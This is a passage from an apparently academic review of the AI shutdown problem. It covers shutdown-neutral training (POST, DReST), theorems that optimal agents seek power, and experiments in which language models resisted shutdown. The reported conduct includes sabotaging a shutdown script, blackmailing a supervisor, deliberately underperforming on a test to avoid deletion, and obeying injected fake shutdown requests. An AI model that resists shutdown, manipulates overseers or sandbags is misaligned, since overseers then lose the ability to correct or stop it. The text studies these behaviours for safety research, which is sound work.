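|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1, with probability 0.9 | 3, with probability 0.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.9, with probability 0.1 | 2.9, with probability 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

An agent that maximises expected utility resists, and one that follows Neutrality+ allows the shutdown.

The designer can change the weight on each run length by rescaling the utility functions, so using a plain sum does not assume that all lengths are equally likely. If a gain in a long run counts for a ninth as much as the same gain in a short run, the agent behaves as if short runs had a probability of 0.9. Allowing shutdown then scores 1.2, and resisting scores 1.1. With any fixed weights that add up to 1, allowing shutdown scores 0.1 higher, which is the utility lost by resisting.

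So the agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it is stopped, but it doesn't need to believe this. It can know that resisting shutdown would work and still give that fact no weight.

An agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs prepares for a stop, unlike an agent that is fully compensated for one (utility indifference). The robot carrying soup fits the lid if a stop has a weight of 0.3, and the agent on the building site makes the machines halt because 9.9 + 0 is more than 10 − 100. However, the agent wouldn't give up anything to repair a loose wire in the off switch, because the repair only makes a stop more likely.

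### From a simpler rule to Neutrality+

In the shutdown example, a weaker condition called Neutrality is enough to make the agent allow shutdown. Neutrality requires the agent to choose X over Y if X is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more. It applies here because allowing shutdown is better at both lengths.

Neutrality doesn't determine whether an agent invests. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can take $1 now or $3 at the next step. Taking the money now yields $1 whether the run is short or long. Waiting yields nothing if the run is short and $3 if it is long, so each option is better at one length. Neutrality+ adds up each option's values at the two lengths, which gives 2 for taking the money now and 3 for waiting, so the agent invests by waiting.

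The extra step requires a fixed exchange rate between utility in short runs and utility in long ones. Developers can set it by training the agent to be indifferent between certain pairs of lotteries. If we write the value in a short run first and the value in a long run second, the argument for investing goes as follows:

1. Investing, at (0, 3), beats a lottery worth (0, 2.8), by Neutrality.
2. If this lottery makes both lengths equally likely, the agent is indifferent between it and a similar lottery worth (1.2, 1.6), because the exchange rate lets utility move from one length to the other.
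3. The lottery worth (1.2, 1.6) beats taking the money now, at (1, 1), by Neutrality.
4. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it therefore prefers investing.

### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward function called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment and earns less for repeating a length. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

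λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. The constant λ is strictly between 0 and 1.

In the first run, the exponent is 0 and the multiplier is 1. Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent repeats its first length in the second run, N is 1 and the multiplier is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95. If it switches, N is 0 and the multiplier is 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. The effect builds up over a series, so after 63 runs of the same length, the multiplier is 0.036 for repeating it again and about 28 for switching.

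An agent that could remember its earlier runs would do best by alternating, without choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by making all the runs in a series look the same to the agent, so it has to use the same probabilities in each. If it chooses the long run with probability p, the expected multiplier in the second run is

0.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.001. An agent that always chooses the same length gets 0.949.

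They measure usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the expected share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it has chosen. The neutrality score is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

They prove that, for any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises expected DReST reward has the highest possible score on both measures. The multiplier is always positive, so collecting a larger share of the coins always increases the reward. Dividing by m makes the best total the same at every length, so the lengths differ only in the multiplier, and its expected value is highest when the agent chooses each length with equal probability. The theorem describes optimal policies, and finding out how close training gets to them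 takes experiments.

### Tests in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on small grids, in a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, using a version of REINFORCE that stores its policy in a table. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs.

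| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 ± 0.043 | 0.936 ± 0.010 |
| DReST | 0.9945 ± 0.0052 | 0.900 ± 0.011 |

An entropy of 0.199 means choosing one length about 97 per cent of the time, and 0.9945 means a split of roughly 54 to 46. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, so varying the length required little extra training. The DReST agents' final usefulness was slightly lower.

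Developers of a more capable system may not know m, the best possible result at each length. To test how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m in a grid with one coin worth 1 and another worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, which means the agent chose each length at least 11 per cent of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough. They suggest that a lower λ would allow larger errors.

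Cullen and colleagues moved from tables to neural networks and tested agents on grids they had not seen in training. They trained the networks with PPO and A2C for 100 million steps and repeated each experiment five times. The DReST agents scored 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C) for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness with both methods. These neutrality scores are well short of an even split. An agent that scored 0.75 in every grid would choose one length about 79 per cent of the time.

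On the new grids, the DReST agents were also 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) more useful than agents with ordinary rewards, but they were less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. If so, other ways of adding randomness might help in the same way.

### Tests with language models

The same team fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written tasks. Each task had four options: the best and worst short runs and the best and worst long runs. On 500 new tasks from different subject areas, both models split their choices almost evenly between the best short run and the best long run, and almost never chose either of the worst runs.

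Choosing at random between runs of known length differs from leaving an off switch alone, so Cullen and colleagues wrote another 500 prompts with the same structure as the example of allowing or resisting shutdown. In each prompt, one option left the chances of shutdown unchanged. The other made a longer run more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score at every length. The models had not trained on choices of this kind.

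| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The training roughly halved the mean probability of influencing shutdown. If it had only made the models more random, that probability should have moved towards 0.5. Qwen's went past 0.5 and Llama's moved further away from it, so the models had learned something more specific.

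A perfectly neutral agent would never choose to influence shutdown in this test. The remaining probability of doing so matters a great deal if a model samples its answers, as many deployed models do. A model that influenced shutdown with probability 0.30 each time would have only a 3 per cent chance of never doing so in ten choices, if those choices were independent. If it always took its most likely answer, it would almost never influence shutdown.

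Three sets of control prompts tested what the models had learned. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score at every length, and was nearly indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Neutrality predicts the first result and is compatible with the second. Qwen only weakly avoided influencing shutdown when this lowered both the expected score and the score at every length, although any agent trying to score well should reject that option. Some of its remaining willingness to influence shutdown may therefore be random. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this improved the score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid such options in general.

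In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the prompts made it explicit that the model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. DReST training reduced how often the model did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

### From random choice to leaving the switch alone

The argument that a DReST agent won't resist shutdown in deployment has five premises:

1. Training makes the agent choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, even in new situations.
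2. Such an agent has preferences between two lotteries only if both have the same set of possible lengths.
3. In deployment, allowing and resisting shutdown do have the same set of possible lengths.
4. The agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them.
5. Resisting shutdown always costs the agent something.

The evidence for random choice in new situations is good for the two language models and weaker for the gridworld agents. Thornley and colleagues argue that an uneven split is enough. Someone who decides by tossing a biased coin and pays to bias it further is still wasting money, because they could have picked the favoured option for free. But as an agent becomes almost certain to choose one length, its random choice turns into a preference, and these experiments don't show at what point the argument fails.

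The premise about lotteries follows from POST and three conditions on rational choice. One condition is that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. If two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST rules out any such pair of outcomes, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder. It seems natural to prefer an option that is better in most cases and never worse. Suppose an agent wants money and there are three equally likely cases:

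| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option is better than the next in two cases, and the agent has no preference in the remaining case because the lengths differ. Under the natural rule, it therefore prefers A to B, B to C and so on down to F, but it also prefers F to A. The other two conditions are that preferences never form a circle like this, and that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would follow some version of this rule. Together, the conditions imply that the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

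The argument depends on the premise that allowing and resisting shutdown have the same possible run lengths. If an agent were certain that allowing shutdown would give a short run and resisting would give a long one, POST would make it choose at random, so it would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could change that probability.

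On this view, an agent sometimes resists when the outcomes are certain but never when they are only 99 per cent certain. A neural network may not make such a sharp distinction, since networks often respond similarly to similar inputs. The language models remained somewhat willing to influence shutdown, as we would expect if some of the random choice carried over, but this could have other causes.

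Thornley illustrates the premise about paying with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent that pays in such cases could get the same shift in probabilities for free, by changing how often it picks each option when it can choose directly. They expect training to remove this waste. If an agent picks at random between two identical cups of coffee, its user probably doesn't care which one it brings, and would object if it spent money to influence the choice.

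This reasoning is less convincing for run length. An agent chooses at random between cups because nobody minds which it picks, but a DReST agent chooses at random between run lengths because its reward function trained it to, even if its user would much prefer the longer run. If the rest of its training rewards finished work, it may reward small sacrifices for a longer run instead of eliminating them.

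Resisting shutdown usually takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. Thornley discusses some exceptions, such as an agent that might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that is the most convenient site. Several switches in different places would make it unlikely that the agent blocks them all by accident.

A more worrying exception is an agent that takes survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose allowing shutdown is worth 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one, as before. Resisting is worth 0 in a short run but 10 in a long one, because an agent that resists and survives concludes that it is powerful enough to make more paperclips. The Neutrality+ totals are 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so the agent resists.

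Thornley answers that surviving after resisting very little would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only slightly. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent keep running. Both replies depend on what the agent happens to believe.

Neutrality+ agents can also manage the news, like the agent in the previous section that built an arm to press its own button. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot before a coin toss, and the robot will resist shutdown on the agent's behalf if the agent's prospects turn out to be good. Building the robot raises the agent's total from 4.5 to about 5.33, because more of its long runs are then high-value. The agent would still build the robot if doing so lowered the value of each run length by up to about 0.42. Thornley expects the losses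 from such commitments to be large enough to deter the agent. After the toss, the agent would no longer resist shutdown if resisting involved any loss.

### What a neutral agent gives up

An agent that doesn't care how long it runs may miss benefits that only a longer run can bring. David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they would be better off not paying their taxes, which overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does the best it can at each length but ignores that it could choose a longer run. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as we put more coins beyond the button that extends a run.

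In the main gridworld, an agent that chooses each length half the time can collect 2.5 on average, ignoring discounting, while one that always presses the button can collect 3. If the long run offered 1,000 instead of 3, the averages would be 501 and 1,000. Both agents would still have a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares an agent's result only with the best possible result at the length it chose.

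Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They reject that measure because an agent can score well on it only by preferring longer runs, and they think such an agent might resist shutdown. They plan to test how well neutral agents pursue goals when the score does not depend on the run length the agent chooses.

In a case Thornley considers, much like the tax example, someone refuses to pay $10 to protect their car because they would rather have kept the money whether or not the windscreen gets smashed. The refusal is a mistake because the owner prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between shorter and longer runs, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But its user may well prefer the longer run, and still loses the benefit.

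A neutral agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns a further $100 if nobody stops it. The chance of being stopped is 1 per cent if it works and 99 per cent if it steals. Working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but stealing pays $1 more than working whether or not the agent is stopped, so a neutral agent steals. For the same reason, a neutral agent chooses the risky option B over option A in the earlier example.

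Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, train it to care about not stealing, and try again. This works if the first theft does limited damage and somebody notices it.

How much the agent gives up also depends on what counts as the end of a run. Thornley suggests counting only the arrival of a particular shutdown signal, so that a breakdown doesn't make the run shorter. A rubbish-collecting robot would then still wait for a gap in the traffic. Suppose the signal comes after four steps whatever the robot does. Crossing at once gives it an even chance of earning 4 or being hit by a car and earning nothing, for an average of 2, while waiting for one step earns 3. But this definition makes the robot neutral only about when the signal arrives, so the designer still has to make sure that the signal stops the robot, either by cutting its power or by training it to obey.

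## Judging agents whose goals are unknown

The calculations so far used a known reward function. Nobody can determine a trained language model's reward function, so nobody can calculate E V(s′) − Z or even tell whether it is positive. Researchers have instead tried to prove what most possible goals would lead an agent to do, and have tested how models respond when interrupted during a task.

### Counting reward functions

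Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many reward functions make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown. They keep the environment fixed, assign a list of rewards to its states in every possible order, and count the orders in which each choice is optimal.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off or walk into a hallway that leads to room A and room B. It can't stop in the hallway, but it stays for good in whichever room it enters, and if it switches off it stays off. Each state gives its own reward for every step the robot spends there. If we multiply both values by 1 − γ, the robot compares

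R(off) with (1 − γ)·R(hallway) + γ·max(R(A), R(B)).

We can assign the rewards 10, 9, 6 and 0 to the four states in 24 ways:

| γ | Orders in which switching off is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.5 | 14 of 24 |
| 0.95 | 8 of 24 |

When γ is close to 1, the single step in the hallway hardly matters. The robot goes to the best state it can stay in, which is the off state in a third of the orders. With 99 rooms instead of two, the off state would be the best such state in one order out of a hundred.

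Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward per step, which corresponds to the limit as γ approaches 1. In any order where switching off is best, swapping the rewards of the off state and room A makes room A best. This pairs each order that favours shutdown with a different one that doesn't, so the orders that favour shutdown can never be a majority. Turner and colleagues leave the case of γ slightly below 1 to future work. In one of their examples, from the video game Pac-Man, one direction leads to a ghost that can end the game at once, while the others lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, including many unrelated to the game's score.

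They also prove a theorem for every γ, but it requires more symmetry. If the robot could stay in the hallway, swapping the rewards of the hallway and the off state would work for any γ. Without that option, a majority can favour shutdown, as the middle row of the table shows.

In this count, the off state keeps giving its reward forever, so Z is R(off)/(1 − γ) and is as uncertain as everything else. The usual episode model instead fixes Z at zero. A robot with γ close to 1 then prefers to be off only if every room has a negative reward. If each room's reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of this is 1 in 4 with two rooms and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. When the off state has an unknown reward of its own, the chances are 1 in 3 and 1 in 11.

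*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. The result depends on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices towards many different outcomes.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that these counts depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. The theorem then favours entering Dreamland. In the hallway example, replacing the off state with nine connected off states would make switching off best in 9 out of 11 orders when γ is close to 1, although the rooms are the same. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could solve the problem by giving them a Dreamland.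 If agents would instead treat its states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

(Thorstad also applies the theorem for every γ to shutdown in Turner and colleagues' own example. That example has states the agent must pass through, like our hallway, so the theorem does not cover shutdown there.)

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a reshuffled version of them. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of orderings of the values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one.

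Turner and colleagues accept in a footnote that some orders may be more likely than others in practice, and they offer the count as a guide for someone with no other information about the reward function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a response to earlier work by Thorstad, defends the idea that power is useful for many goals but accepts that this may predict little about behaviour. It argues that the prediction is more reliable for agents with a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This reply is reasonable for a very powerful agent but doesn't help much with a coding assistant that someone stops halfway through a file.

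### Counting only goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues' count includes many goals that training would rule out. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) keeps only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. More than one can remain. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

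Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get from there to any state it visited in training, so training doesn't determine the rewards ahead. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the reward for shutting down counts only once. The proof again swaps rewards:

1. Suppose shutting down is optimal and gives a reward of x. Elsewhere there is a state with reward y that the agent could keep returning to. Let V be the number of visits it could make, with later visits discounted. Then x is at least V·y.
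2. If V is greater than 1, x is greater than y, leaving ties aside.
3. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down now gives y, and the other plan gives at least V·x, which is more. The agent therefore avoids shutdown.
4. The new reward function fits the training just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training.

If there are n states like this, each reward function that favours shutdown can be matched with n others that favour avoiding it. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these reward functions, the probability that it avoids shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), or 90 per cent for nine states.

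γ determines which states count. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and stay there, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent has more reasons to continue the episode.

The theorem needs the assumption about negative rewards. If every state gave a reward of −1, the agent would shut down to avoid further penalties, and swapping the rewards would change nothing because they are identical. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether an agent with unknown goals expects the rest of its run to be worth having.

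In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad mainly objects that the goals that fit the training are not equally likely. Someone who first comes across an unattended albino snake could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The number of alternatives doesn't make walking away unlikely, because the person has learned about theft and cruelty from other situations. Thorstad argues that large models also learn general features that carry over to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either.

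Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. To see how much the conclusion depends on it, suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown k times as likely as each of its n partners. The chance of avoiding shutdown is then at least n/(k + n). With nine partners, this minimum is 90 per cent when k = 1 and 10 per cent when k = 81. So in this model, only a strong tendency to learn the right goal would make resistance unlikely.

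The strength of the tendency depends on what the agent learned in training, so it can differ between an agent that learned to follow shutdown requests after seeing many of them and one that has never seen any. Thorstad agrees that including such requests in training would probably improve safety.

### An argument from preferences alone

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, doesn't count goals at all. The agent in this argument can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about it, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates:

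1. Menu-independence: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Monotonicity: if two lotteries have the same two results, it prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the result it likes better.
4. Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: it doesn't mind if probability moves from one result to another when it is indifferent between the two.
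5. Backward induction: it predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this prediction to evaluate its present actions.
6. Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it doesn't care what it did to the button, only what happens as a result.

Let U be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button and P what it expects if somebody does. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Backward induction reduces each action to a lottery between U and P. Under the sixth assumption, the agent doesn't mind which action produced the lottery. By monotonicity, it therefore tries to prevent a press if it prefers U, since that gives it a 90 per cent chance of U, and tries to cause one if it prefers P.

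This is the same pattern as βΔ(E V(s′) − Z), but it requires only a preference, not numerical rewards. Thornley adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. The earlier machine, for example, will give up as much as 80 when fully patient but only 2.17 when β = 0.9. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between U and P, which is why Thornley's later work trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs.

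Thorstad doesn't dispute the first five assumptions but argues that a request to shut down changes the agent's situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general and still prefer to stop when someone asks.

One reason an agent might accept shutdown is that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent if all is well and −100 if something has gone badly wrong, while stopping is worth 0. If the probability of a bad case is 1 per cent, carrying on is worth 8.9 on average without a request. Now suppose operators request a shutdown in 90 per cent of the bad cases and 5 per cent of the good ones. A request raises the probability of a bad case to about 15 per cent and lowers the value of carrying on to about −7, so the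 agent prefers to stop. The agent also benefits from letting operators make requests. It can expect 9.3 if it stops whenever they ask, compared with 8.9 if it blocks all requests.

This result depends on how often the operators raise false alarms. If they also made requests in half of the good cases, carrying on after a request would still be worth about 8. An agent that had to stop at every request could expect only 4.85, so it would do better to block the requests.

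An agent may also care about respecting people's wishes for its own sake. Such an agent is not indifferent between following a request and ignoring it, even if everything afterwards is the same, so the sixth assumption fails.

Both objections assume that the agent's goals include some of what people care about. If the bad case were also worth 10 to the agent, a request would give it no reason to stop. Someone who doesn't know an agent's goals can't rule this out. Thorstad replies that this kind of indifference needs its own argument. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want, but that it is a much bigger claim to say they would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe.

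Thorstad is mainly concerned with shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. For less serious cases, Thorstad grants that the theorem may describe some models well, such as those in the following experiment.

### Interrupting language models at work

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

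When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the models were also told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted their task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that still clearer instructions completely removed the behaviour in three leading models. It was enough to explain that complying meant continuing to ask for problems. Giving a reason for the shutdown also worked, even though the reason was that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

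If the models had been resisting to protect their own future, this reason should have made them resist more. The result suggests instead that the original instructions conflicted. The models had a task to finish and no clear indication that the shutdown message took priority. But there is also some evidence of self-protection. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SURVAIVAL* that, in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, telling a model it would never run again modestly increased sabotage by models that already resisted.

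A model may also resist shutdown because it doubts that the request is genuine. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to remove this doubt by giving agents a way to check a request's digital signature. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on software tasks and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse or check the signature first. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six requests at ten positions, and collected 63,000 responses.

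Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, the figure was 1.4 per cent. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

Without the signature check, rates were much higher for some models. On Terminal-Bench 2, Kimi K3's rose from 3.9 to 29.1 per cent and Fable 5's from 0 to 23 per cent, while Qwen's was 47.5 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 of these, while Qwen obeyed none. The same caution that leads Qwen to ignore requests also protects it from fake ones, which measuring only how often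 it ignores requests would not show.

The models' stated reasons were also mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2, the models called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22 per cent. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt about the sender probably does not explain most of those.

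### Separating lost value from other explanations

A model could resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goals, because its instructions conflict, or because its training data contain many stories about machines that fight for survival. All three can produce the same refusal. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary how much shutdown would interfere with the model's goals and how much influence the model has over the shutdown, while keeping the wording of the request the same.

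The episode model predicts how much an agent should give up to lower its chance of being stopped. Suppose a patient agent has ten jobs left, each worth 1, and can lower the chance of an immediate stop from 50 to 10 per cent. It should give up as much as 0.4 × 10 = 4 to do so. With two jobs left it should give up at most 0.8, and with none left it should give up nothing. If it can lower the chance only from 50 to 40 per cent, it should give up at most 1 with ten jobs left.

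The other explanations predict different patterns:

| Change | A stop forfeits value | Instructions conflict | Imitation of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work left | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance may continue |
| Ten jobs left instead of two | Gives up five times as much | Little change | Little change |
| Another system will finish the work | No resistance if only the finished work matters to the agent | Little change | Little change |
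| Less influence over the stop | Gives up less, in proportion | Little change | Little change |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes first | Little change, unless the agent values following it | No resistance | Depends on the wording |

An experiment that only compares finished with unfinished work can't show whether an agent resists shutdown because it would lose value or because its instructions conflict, since both explanations predict that resistance ends with the task. Varying the amount of work left is more informative.

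ShutdownMod comes close to this by varying when the request arrives. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. This would fit an agent that earns its reward on completion, like the robot on the stairs, which had more to lose as it neared the delivery. But on Terminal-Bench 2, the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent near the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. Biyani and colleagues also point out that position in a conversation doesn't measure how much of the work is done.

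One of their six requests tells the agent that the requesting team has cancelled the task and won't use its changes, which removes much of the value of continuing. This request had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three collections. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. The episode model predicts a difference in this direction, but so does the explanation based on conflicting instructions, because cancelling the task removes the instruction that conflicts with the request. A message saying that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt did almost as well on SWE-chat, at 0.4 per cent, although it didn't say that the work had lost its value.

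### Changing what the model would lose

Zhang and colleagues vary more directly how much is lost when an agent is stopped. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own error. The agent acts through simulated tools, so the researchers can check what it does as well as what it says. A language model judges whether the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change, and fixed rules check whether the desired step happened.

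Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed this behaviour, which Zhang and colleagues call self-preservation, in 26.4 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures aren't comparable with ShutdownMod's because they include protests by agents that then comply and cases where an agent hands back a decision the person had left to it.

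For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote versions that each reduced one of eight pressures towards self-preservation. With all eight at full strength, agents both showed self-preservation and failed to bring about the desired outcome in 24 per cent of runs. Three of the changes bear most directly on lost value:

| Change | Blocked outcomes, from 24% | Runs where the agent cited its own fate, from 10% | Runs where it cited the task, from 12% |
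|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction instead of permanent deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work gets done without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| A better successor is available | 19%, not a clear difference | 9% | 9% |

In the episode model, a deleted agent loses everything it would have gained by continuing, while a restricted agent keeps some of it. The first row fits this prediction, but it also fits imitation of stories, since stories about threatened machines are usually about deletion, not reduced permissions.

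The second row is harder to explain by imitation. In the original scenarios, the fallback had about a 30 per cent chance of covering the work. If an agent cared only about the work, valued it at 10, and was certain it would get done if the agent stayed, a stop would be worth 3. With full cover, a stop would also be worth 10, and the agent would have no reason to resist. Blocked outcomes fell by only a third with full cover, so most of the blocking must have other causes. Agents cited the task half as often, but cited their own fate as often as before.

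Zhang and colleagues also made the threats more dramatic in one set of versions, and blocked outcomes fell by 6 percentage points. Resistance might have risen if the models were acting out stories, though the exaggerated threats may have been less believable. Anthropic researchers had found something similar in a test where a model could blackmail a supervisor to avoid a shutdown. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it stated it was a test.

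These averages combine very different results from different models. Replacing deletion with restriction lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points, while none of the eight changes made much difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results from other experiments also conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which removing a threat of deletion almost eliminated scheming by one model given a particular prompt, and another in which a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on whether agents took a forbidden shortcut.

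### Changing who bears the loss

Four further comparisons keep the agent's decision the same and change what is at stake:

| Decision | Self-preservation in one version | In the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts to train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
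| Deleting the agent's own memory | 54% if it holds the only copy of a clinic's notes | 10% if it doesn't |
| Tagging a service that should go in a cost cut | 51% if the service is the agent | 64% if it is an ordinary tool |

The first two comparisons are the best evidence here that some models act to avoid a loss to themselves. In the knowledge test, an agent has to give wrong answers on purpose to avoid deletion, and it has no competing instruction to continue a task. Conflicting instructions therefore probably don't explain the difference, although the models could still be imitating stories.

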